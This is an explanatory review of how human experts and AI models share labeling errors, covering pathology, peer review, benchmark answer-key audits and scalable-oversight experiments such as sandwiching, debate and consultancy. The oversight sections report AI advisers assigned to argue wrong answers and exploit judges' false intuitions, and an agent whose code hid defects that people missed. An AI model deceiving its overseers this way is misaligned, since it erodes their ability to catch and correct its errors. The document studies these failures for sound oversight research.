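In 17 of the 240 cases, the panel initially disagreed, then chose a diagnosis that differed from the practising pathologists' most common one. Between 27 and 30 pathologists had read each biopsy, so most of these differences are unlikely to be due to random error. Either the practising pathologists tended to make the same mistake, or the panel applied a standard of its own. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the practising pathologists' do. Replacing the panel's answer with the more common one in all 17 cases hardly changed the results.

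Allison and colleagues report that the panel eventually agreed on a diagnosis in every case, whereas the reviewers of HLE-Verified left 689 items undecided. The panel's task was to produce a reference diagnosis for each biopsy, so its agreement doesn't necessarily mean the biopsies were clearer than the HLE-Verified items.

Most of the disagreement over atypia therefore seems to concern where to draw the line, while at least one disagreement over invasive cancer came from missed evidence. Inconsistency may have contributed to both, but these comparisons can't measure it because they use only one reading per pathologist. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* measured it for another task. Pathologists scored the same 15 tumour samples on two days, judging how many cells carried PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment.

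Pathologists changed their answer in 4.1% of 4,441 repeat readings when asked whether the sample reached a 1% threshold, and in 8.6% when the threshold was 50%. If readings differ from a pathologist's usual answer at random, a reversal rate of 8.6% means that about 4.5% of single readings differ from it. The pathologists may have remembered some samples, which would make them look more consistent than they are, and the training may have changed how they scored. A category as uncertain as atypia could produce many more reversals.

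### Two committees for the same papers

Peer reviewers judge a paper's importance as well as its correctness, so differences of opinion matter more in their work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%), according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882 (23%), according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random in 2021 would have disagreed on 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

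On 24 of the papers from 2021, each committee was unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite decisions. With only one committee, the organisers would have seen no disagreement about those papers.

Many of the splits were close calls. The area chairs, who recommended a decision for each paper, could mark a paper as one that might move up or down a level. Counting these near misses as agreement removes about 30% of the splits and lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. Beygelzimer and colleagues later surveyed the chairs and got answers about 99 of the split papers. In 48% of the answers, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The chairs who answered may have been unusually diligent, and chairs from both committees answered for only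 18 papers.

Other splits arose because one committee noticed an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other missed. The conference finally rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it judged that each had a fatal flaw. That is only 2% of the splits, but this count leaves out less serious flaws and papers whose flaws both committees missed. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, which is a difference in standards.

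Roughly a third to a half of the 2021 splits were therefore borderline decisions that inconsistency or a slightly stricter standard could have changed. At least a few per cent involved missed flaws. The rest were a mixture of missed flaws and differing views about what makes a paper worth accepting, in proportions the survey doesn't show.

Reviewers also seem to have had different ideas about which papers raised ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three were on both lists. The two sets agreed on about 96% of papers because nearly all went unflagged, yet kappa was only 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to uncertainty about which papers to flag.

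Cortes and Lawrence analysed about 6,000 review scores from 2014 with a model that splits each score into parts, much as a label can be split. They estimated a variance of 1.28 for the judgment that a paper's reviewers shared, 0.24 for how lenient or strict each reviewer was in general, and 1.27 for a reviewer's particular reaction to a paper. After adjusting for leniency, they concluded that about half the variance in scores was subjective.

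However, each reviewer scored a paper only once, so the 1.27 combines lasting opinions, passing moods, and flaws that one reviewer noticed and another missed. The shared part, which Cortes and Lawrence call the paper's objective quality, also includes any mistakes that all the reviewers made.

Their estimate may also overstate how much reviewers' judgments have in common. They compare the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores with the model's prediction of 0.50, but that prediction is for pairs of single reviewers. For averages of three reviewers, the same variances imply a correlation of about 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between averages would mean that only about 29% of the variance in a single reviewer's adjusted score is common to the two committees. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers of the same copy influenced one another in discussion, which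 the model would count as shared judgment.

Cortes and Lawrence warn against making committees as consistent as possible. They argue that varied mistakes may be better than consistent ones, which could keep out a whole type of paper. Authors whose work one committee misjudges can submit it elsewhere. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, they traced 680 and found that 427 had appeared in other venues. One of the rejected papers has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

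## Can AI models reveal errors that human labelers share?

Adding more specialists doesn't fix a blind spot they share, but a labeler with different strengths and weaknesses might catch the errors it causes. Language models could be such labelers, since they cost little per question and have learned from far more text than any specialist has read. If several models give the same answer and it differs from the human label, the label may well be wrong, but the models may also share a mistake.

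Audits from late 2026 used this method to find many wrong labels on a test that is fairly easy for current models. On harder questions, a model that gave the same answer every time was often wrong. Little of this evidence concerns errors that most experts would make, because many of the wrong labels look like slips by whoever wrote or compiled the test.

### Correlation with each other and with people

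Suppose a program flags a question whenever all the models give the same answer and it differs from the reference answer. The share of flags that point to a wrong reference answer is

e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

where *e* is the share of wrong reference answers, *a* is how often the models unite against a wrong one, and *b* is how often they unite on the same mistake when the reference answer is correct.

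Suppose 300 of 10,000 reference answers are wrong, and the models flag 120 of them by agreeing on a different answer. If the models also agree on a wrong answer to 10 of the other 9,700 questions, 92% of the flagged reference answers are actually wrong. If they do so on 800, only 13% are.

The value of *b* depends almost entirely on how strongly the models' errors correlate with each other. If three models each erred independently on 10% of four-option questions and chose evenly among the wrong options, they would all pick the same wrong one about once in 9,000 questions. Correlation with the human labelers' errors instead lowers *a*. Models that have learned the labelers' misconception will match the wrong reference answer, so the program will never flag the question.

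Comparing models with human labels doesn't reveal how correlated the models' errors are. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) compared models from three developers with human marks on about 1,000 short answers. On a pass-or-fail basis, the models disagreed with the human mark on 154, 159 and 169 answers. If those disagreements were independent, all three models would have disagreed with the human mark on about 4 answers, but they did on 89. The models may all have been too strict or too lenient in the same way. But many of the 89 human marks may also have been wrong, since a single wrong mark can make all three models look mistaken when they are right.

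### Sixty-nine disputed questions in MMLU

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried the method on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They counted a question as disputed if all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the answer key. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key and six remained unresolved. The models' answer was correct for 61 of the 63. One of the remaining two had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose a different option from the models.

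Even if all six unresolved keys are correct, 91% of the flags were right, and the models agreed on a mistake for only about one in 900 of the questions with correct keys. The evidence is strongest for 34 of the 63 wrong keys, because MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had already corrected them. Yue and Vance identified the other 29 among the 35 disputed questions that MMLU-Redux had not covered. They knew that twelve models had rejected each key, which could have made them more likely to judge it wrong.

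The method also missed most known errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in this set of questions, and all the models gave the same alternative answer for only 34 of them (40%). For the other 51, at least one model gave the wrong reference answer or the models split between alternatives. Some models may have memorised the wrong key, since MMLU has been public for years. If 40% is typical, there are about 158 wrong keys in the whole set, or 3% of the questions. The true number is higher if experts and models tend to overlook the same errors.

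Many of these errors were probably not blind spots. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMLU-Redux, describes a question whose source gives the answer as B while MMLU lists C, which anyone who looked up the source would notice. A question in Yue and Vance's study asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both would fall. The models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same. That is the standard textbook treatment, so most economists would probably have corrected the key too.

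*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) offers a check that needs no new expert review. It used VQA v2, a set of questions about images in which ten people answered each question. At most three of the ten had given the official answer on 13% of all questions, but on 53% of the questions that every model failed. One official answer was "dissecting worm", which two people had given, while the models answered "craft" or "examining specimen". The models' joint failures therefore point toward doubtful labels, though this check can't find a mistake that all ten people made.

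### A medical audit by a model

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 questions from four medical tests to twelve models from six developers. On 107 questions, all twelve models were wrong, and on 94 of these at least eight chose the same wrong answer.

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, then audited the keys. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that every model had missed (61%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed (13%). No clinician checked its judgments. If Opus 5.5 had learned the same misconception as the other models, it would have confirmed their mistake. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that models trained on overlapping web data can share mistakes, and they say the questions deserve review rather than calling them errors.

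Some of the questions look bad. In one, the models all answered that a certain disability score is not an adequate measure of stroke outcome on its own, but the answer key had the opposite. Other questions had garbled answer options, which any careful reader could spot, or depended on whether a study's qualified finding counted as "yes" or "maybe". That choice is often ambiguous, and a consensus among models doesn't make either answer correct.

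The same study contains evidence that the models' errors are far from independent. The twelve models were right about 82% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 99% of the time, but the actual vote scored 88.0%, slightly below the best single model. Wrong answer keys that every model rejected can account for at most 3.5 points of the 11-point gap. Much of the rest probably comes from questions that were hard for most of the models.

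### Eight answers from one small model

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses "unanimous" in a narrower sense. The main experiments sampled eight answers to each question from a single model, Qwen3-8B, which is small by current standards. A vote was unanimous if all eight answers were the same. This resembles asking one grader to mark the same proof eight times, so voting mainly removes occasion noise.

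| Test | Questions with a unanimous first vote | Unanimous votes that contradicted the key |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (medicine) | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

These figures count every disagreement with the answer key as the model's mistake, so wrong keys inflate them. Nananukul and Kejriwal's results give a rough idea of how much. On MedQA, a US licensing test, Qwen3-8B's unanimous vote contradicted the key on 100 questions. The best models in their study missed only 68 of the test's 1,273 questions. If those models never reproduced a wrong key, at most 68 keys were wrong. Even if all 68 were among Qwen3-8B's 100, the model would still have been unanimously wrong on 32 questions, or 4.3% of its unanimous votes. If only the 12 questions that all their models missed had wrong keys, the rate would be at least 11.8%.

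The result on MedMCQA, which draws on Indian entrance exams, is much less certain. Qwen3-8B's unanimous votes contradicted the answer key on about 12% of all questions, while the best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's sample missed 16%. Errors in the key could in principle explain the entire 22.3% rate. If they account only for the questions that all twelve models missed, the rate falls to about 14%. On MedXpertQA, an expert-level test, Qwen3-8B scored close to chance. Key errors could explain most of the 79% only if they affected a large share of the test's questions.

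HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, another model of the same size but trained for medical reasoning, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA votes. This suggests that at least half of Qwen3-8B's 13.4% error rate came from the model itself, although the two models were not unanimous on the same questions.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model would abandon a wrong answer when given documents that argued against that answer. Qwen3-8B changed between 14% and 27% of its wrong unanimous votes and between 3% and 6% of its correct ones. A vote that changed was therefore more likely to have been wrong than one that didn't, but most of the wrong votes stayed the same.

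Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce repeated errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, keeping each model otherwise the same, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Reasoning raised that probability in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. For the larger model, it rose from 61% to 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

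Part of this effect could have come from comparing different problems, because the model gets fewer of them wrong when it reasons. But the effect was almost as large when Althoubi used only problems on which the model had made at least two errors with reasoning and at least two without. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which the model was mostly wrong from 37% to 14%, so mistakes became rarer but more consistent. Althoubi measured repetition within one model, so the results don't show whether reasoning also makes models from different developers converge on the same wrong answers.

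### Mistakes in the texts that models learn from

Models and people can share an error because both learned it from the same source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested this by having five models answer 59 questions from memory about official texts that were published with an error and later corrected by the publisher. Of the answers that committed to one version, 45% gave the erroneous one. All five models gave the corrected version on six questions and the erroneous version on three. On one of those three, about an EU regulation on plastics that touch food, all five models answered that a certain test was not mandatory. This matched the original text, but the correction makes the test mandatory.

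Three questions out of nine is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately chose questions where an error was circulating. But a lawyer who had read only the published text would agree with all five models, and only the official correction would show that she and the models were wrong.

### Alleged errors in published papers

Errors in published research are more likely to be shared mistakes than a misprinted answer key is, because several qualified people have usually read the work. In November 2026, a widely shared post reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026) objected in *In defense of astrophysics* that many of them were the AI's errors. The post mentioned 50,000 papers, but most had received only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

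Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, checked a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a statement that simulations matched the observed relation between galaxies' masses and their chemical make-up. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The proposed correction relied on a single calibration that the field generally avoids. He had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he was an author of one of the works listed as criticising it. His checks can't establish an error rate for all 872 claims because they covered only a few, from papers he happened to know. The first claim was also partly a dispute about how strongly a paper may word its conclusions.

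AI reviewers do better when a person can check the alleged error by recalculating. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 possible mistakes that a checker based on GPT-5 had flagged in published AI papers, and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker looked for errors in formulas, calculations, figures and the like, and ignored matters of judgment such as novelty.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, reports similar success on a smaller scale. He had AI check a few dozen published mathematics papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in a paper he had co-written, where he had long wondered about a subtle calculation. Authors and referees had let these mistakes through, so the errors were shared in a weak sense. These blind spots may have come from limited time, as was probably the case for FrontierMath's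 reviewers. A mathematician who reworked the calculations might have found the mistakes without AI.

### Difficulty, model strength and the final check

On MMLU, the twelve models all agreed on a wrong answer for about 0.1% of the questions with correct keys. On MedQA, Qwen3-8B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer on up to 8% of all questions. If 3% of the keys were wrong and the models caught 40% of those, about nine in ten flagged keys would be wrong at the first rate and about one in eight at the second. The two studies differ in several ways, including the number of models, so the gap has no single cause. Difficulty clearly matters, though, because Qwen3-8B's unanimous votes were wrong 13% of the time on its easiest test and 79% of the time on its hardest.

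Joint failure by models has the same weakness as a signal of wrong answer keys. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), people reviewed every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam, and none in a doctoral exam. The other questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model had not seen.

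Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, try to remove the effect of difficulty by replacing the wrong options with city names. The listed answer should then be easy to pick, so if a model still rejects it, there is more reason to suspect the question. They use such failures only to decide which questions people should review first, because the replacement can itself cause mistakes.

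Stronger models give better flags, at least for objective errors. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, an earlier test on 83 papers with known serious errors, no model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of any model's flags were right. The GPT-5 checker's 83% is far higher, though the studies chose papers and counted errors differently. Results from small or old models may not hold for newer ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings about language models and concluded that 44% had largely disappeared in newer models. The error rates for Qwen3-8B are therefore weak evidence about current leading models. But the astrophysics claims came from a strong model, so using a strong model is not enough when the question is open-ended.

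When people and models apply different standards, their disagreements can also look like errors. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes 74 cases in which one person contradicted seven unanimous AI judges. A physician's review suggested that people and models often followed different rules, for example on whether to penalise a mistake in material the question had not asked for. OpenAI's engineers and AI agents seem to have differed in much the same way over SWE-Bench Pro. The seven judges in the medical exam study also came from only two developers, so their unanimity was less impressive than it would have been from seven independent judges.

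The person who makes the final check may share the mistake. If nearly all specialists misremember a theorem, they will reject a correct objection from an AI system as confidently as Torrey rejected the objection about galaxies. HLE-Verified's experts could see the models' answers when they decided, but seeing an unexpected answer helps only if the expert can follow the argument behind it. An AI system is therefore most useful against a shared human error when it produces something people can check without relying on their memory or training, such as a counterexample, a corrected calculation or the text of an official correction.

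In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports a search for counterexamples of this kind. AI found major errors in about 6% of 656 mathematics preprints from before August 2026, but in only 2 of 137 from August and September. Many of his colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, which may explain the drop. If so, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that both the authors and the models missed, and a similar model will find few of them.

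## How do human judges fail in scalable oversight experiments?

A person checking an AI system's answer may know much less about the subject than the system does. Scalable oversight experiments recreate this situation with questions whose answers specialists already know, so researchers can tell when the person, called the judge, is wrong. Several people often judge the same questions, which gives some indication of whether their mistakes are random or shared.

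### Between the model and the specialists

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed the basic design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of specialists. The ordinary people act as judges and try to get correct answers with the model's help but without consulting specialists. At the end, specialists check how well the judges did.

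In its 2022 study, Anthropic used a simpler version that replaced the specialists with the answer keys of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and QuALITY. QuALITY is a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which the judges had to answer within five minutes. Four people took each test, with an AI chat assistant for 100 questions and without it for another 100. They could ask the assistant anything.

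| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66% | 50% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |

People with the assistant clearly outperformed both unaided people and the model. Combining their answers by vote was less successful, removing about a tenth of the individual errors on MMLU and about 40% on QuALITY. If four people are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, their vote should be right about 92% of the time. On MMLU the vote was right 78% of the time, so most of the remaining errors were probably shared.

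The MMLU panel was also overconfident. Its vote gave 84 of the 100 answers the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those were correct. These answers accounted for about 16 of the panel's 22 mistakes. The overconfidence arose partly because the vote multiplied the four people's stated probabilities as if their errors were independent, and partly because the individuals were themselves overconfident.

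The samples are small, and the judges learned the correct answer after every question, which nobody supervising a more capable system could expect. Anthropic also excluded a fifth person from each test. These two people scored 84% and 89% on their own, better than the model. The design requires judges who know less than the model, but excluding these two made it harder to see cases where the assistant didn't help.

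### Answering what one knows

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed 399 of the MMLU conversations. Judges who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. Judges were most accurate when they had not consulted the assistant. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that judges often answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

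A judge can score well without checking the model's answers if she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest. Suppose she knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses the others from four options, so she gets about 55 right on her own. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the other 60, she gets 76 right, far more than either gets alone. Yet she has accepted all 24 of the model's mistakes on the questions she couldn't answer. Her improvement over the model comes entirely from the questions she already knew, so it disappears once the model knows everything she knows.

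The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because people also have longer conversations about harder questions. The explanation also doesn't account for the QuALITY results, where nobody knew the stories beforehand and the length of the conversation made no difference. Some judges asked the assistant for quotations and looked them up in the story, so they had evidence that didn't depend on trusting the assistant. That may be why their errors were less alike.

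A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes a first attempt to test judges on questions whose answers they were unlikely to know. Each of 192 people discussed four two-option questions with GPT-3.5, which initially answered three of the four correctly. The judges' accuracy rose from about 56% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's initial answers.

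Judges chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the judge got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. But judges also rejected about 100 of the 576 correct initial answers, which more than cancelled the gain.

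Half the judges first read the model's arguments for both options. These judges were right more often than the others when the initial answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

### Twenty minutes of research

In the main experiment, judges had more time and could use the internet. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and asked each 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in the verb for crying.

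For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, a 2023 model, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). The instructions described its answers as usually but not always correct. Half the participants also received six AI-generated suggestions of what to look up, such as the exact meaning of each Lojban verb. Everyone revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and then gave their final probabilities.

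The group with research guidance was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4.

For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, a specialist thought at least one of the six suggestions would probably lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. On average, though, only 39% of the suggestions met that standard, and following one up could take a long time.

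In both groups, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One participant had struggled to understand a legal question and sided with the AI because it was usually right. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes, in this case that the AI was probably right.

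Some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose a judge is 75% confident in the AI's answer, and a search would find a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. Her confidence should rise to 80% if she finds none and drop to 33% if she finds one. She will find nothing against most wrong answers and become surer of them, but her average confidence in wrong answers should still fall, to about 66%. However poor the search, this average should never rise if judges weigh their findings correctly, but in the experiment it did. With only 12 wrong answers, a few unusually misleading questions could have affected the result, but the participants probably gave too much weight to finding nothing, or to finding support for part of an answer.

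An error is systematic rather than random if it grows in the same direction for many people as they put in more work. If people had accepted the wrong answers out of carelessness, 20 minutes of research would have given them a chance to notice, and their average confidence should have fallen. If the research had confused them, some would have become more confident and others less, and the changes would have largely cancelled out.

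Lack of motivation also doesn't explain well why participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. The last 39 participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and the same happened with them. Still, participants moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference and were not simply copying.

The experiment doesn't separate confirmation bias from a lack of knowledge. A judge who can't follow a surgical article may miss the contradiction in it even if she hasn't seen the AI's answer. Randomly assigning some people to research the same questions without seeing that answer would test whether seeing it makes a difference.

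### Differences between questions and between people

Recchia and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the probabilities that participants assigned to the correct option, measured as log-odds. The standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people. The odds assigned to the correct option were about 2.3 times as high as usual on a question one standard deviation easier than average, but only about 1.3 times as high for a person one standard deviation better than average.

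The question therefore mattered much more than the person judging it, as one would expect if people found the same questions hard. But the two figures do not fully divide the errors into shared and random ones. Neither figure includes a person's slip on one particular question. The spread between questions includes easy questions that everyone got right, and it may also reflect the participants all reading the same AI answers, which pulled them together toward the correct option on some questions and the wrong one on others.

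In the group without guidance, the spread of total scores also suggests that there were some questions most participants got right and others most got wrong. If everyone had an independent 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, luck alone would spread their scores by about 6 percentage points, but this group's spread was only 4 points. The group with guidance had a spread of 6 points, so its scores are less informative.

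Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches. According to Recchia and colleagues, their average accuracy was also 73%, but their scores had a spread of 12 points. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have helped the weakest judges and hurt the strongest, leaving the average unchanged but making the errors more alike. If so, voting would improve accuracy more for people who work without the AI than for people who have all read the same AI answer. This group was too small to establish that, and its members were not assigned at random.

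Recchia and colleagues stress that their results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They tested only simple kinds of help, on non-experts and with two-option questions. Specialists might have been harder to mislead, and a better method might have helped even these judges.

### One adviser or two

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that each system will expose the other's false claims. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that some formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as correct by definition. In experiments, however, the judges can be wrong.

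*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) was an early success. The advisers were human, many of them university debaters. They had read a story and could show the judge only short quotations from it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), the AI model GPT-4o argued about COVID-19 before 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views. In the largest of the three studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology before 507 judges, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic.

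| Experiment | Advisers | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

The rows can't be compared with each other because their questions differed too much. Within each row, debate did better than consultancy except when GPT-4 argued about the stories, perhaps because GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged.

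Michael and colleagues examined the mistakes that judges made with human advisers, about 25 in debates and 25 in consultancies. A mistake could have several causes. In 38% of the debate mistakes, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round. Another judge might well have avoided these errors. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Adding judges would help less here, because they would all depend on the same adviser. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply the missing evidence.

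A further 29% of the debate mistakes and 24% of the consultancy mistakes involved a dishonest adviser who exploited a judge's false intuition. Whether these errors are random depends on how many people share the intuition, which the classification doesn't show. The judges had no strong opinions beforehand, so the experiment could not test for confirmation bias.

The COVID-19 study did test people with strong opinions, and they deferred to the consultant surprisingly often. When a judge was initially right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge kept the right answer in only 49% of 140 sessions. When a judge was initially wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, the judge switched to it in 75% of 83 sessions. Judges switched more often when the consultant was right, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Judges with mainstream views went from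 a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

Confirmation bias and deference can push a judge in opposite directions. A person who clung to her own view of the virus would have resisted the bad consultant. In the experiment on law, surgery and Lojban, both biases pushed participants toward agreeing with the AI, because they had little opinion of their own and already expected it to be right.

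Consultancy is also a fairly weak baseline. A judge who always believes the consultant gets half the questions right, because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. If the model instead gives its own best answer, a judge who always believes it is right as often as the model. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that had outperformed believing the model's own answer, with human judges and a leading model. Debate didn't outperform it in Carro and colleagues' experiment either. GPT-5.2, their AI judge, chose the correct statement 85% of the time before reading any debate, so people could have done much better than 58% by asking it. Debate is meant for cases in which nobody knows whether a model's own answer can be trusted, but a method that leaves people so much less accurate than the model is hard to rely on.

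### Where more judges helped

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several people who had read debates. Individual judges in the combined sample were right 61.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a vote and 65.3% for a vote weighted by confidence. The small gain doesn't necessarily mean that the judges shared their errors, because a vote of three judges who are each right 61% of the time gains only about five points even if their errors are independent. Group discussion barely changed accuracy, which was 63% before and 62% after.

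*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer contrast between tasks. More than 420 people without specialist training answered questions from nine existing tests, and the study compared individual answers with a vote among up to three people.

| Task | One person | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that people can look up | 58.5% | 69.4% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 51.5% | 61.1% |
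| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Detecting deception (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 73.3% |

For facts that people could look up, a vote would have been right 63% to 73% of the time if errors were independent, depending on how often wrong answers matched. The actual figure is within that range, so many of the mistakes were probably random. On Humanity's Last Exam, hardly anyone knew the answers, so voting could not supply them. The result for deception is more worrying because individuals did fairly well. If the task had two options, a vote with independent errors would have been right about 82% of the time. Some of the shortfall may be chance because there were only 60 questions, but the judges may well have fallen for the same deceptions.

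For questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. This would make their errors more alike, because they all saw the suggestions in the same order of likelihood.

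Overconfidence appears in practical work too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Participants were often very confident even when they missed the defects. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. If most people run the same generic checks, most will miss the same defects.

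### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judges can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose five graders reject a flawed proof, but four of them object to a harmless step on page three and overlook the misapplied theorem on page nine. Those four would have accepted the proof if page three had been written more clearly.

Datasets with marked flaws let researchers score a judge's verdict separately from the reason given for it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) introduced five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and recorded where the flawed ones went wrong or why.

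Judges can score well on their verdicts but much worse on identifying the flaw. In one programming task, judges decided whether an argument about a piece of code was sound. Human experts scored 0.89 for their verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but identified the recorded problem in only 60% of the flawed arguments. When a flawed argument still reached the right conclusion about the code, they identified the problem only 26% of the time, and the best AI model did so 40% of the time. Some of these apparent misses may be due to ambiguity, because experts often described the problems differently. An AI model also decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error.

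An oversight experiment could give each flawed solution to several judges and record what they object to. If their objections fall on different harmless steps, the errors are probably random. If they all object to the same harmless step, they probably share a misconception. If they all miss the same known flaw, they have a blind spot. Researchers cannot distinguish the first two cases from verdicts alone.

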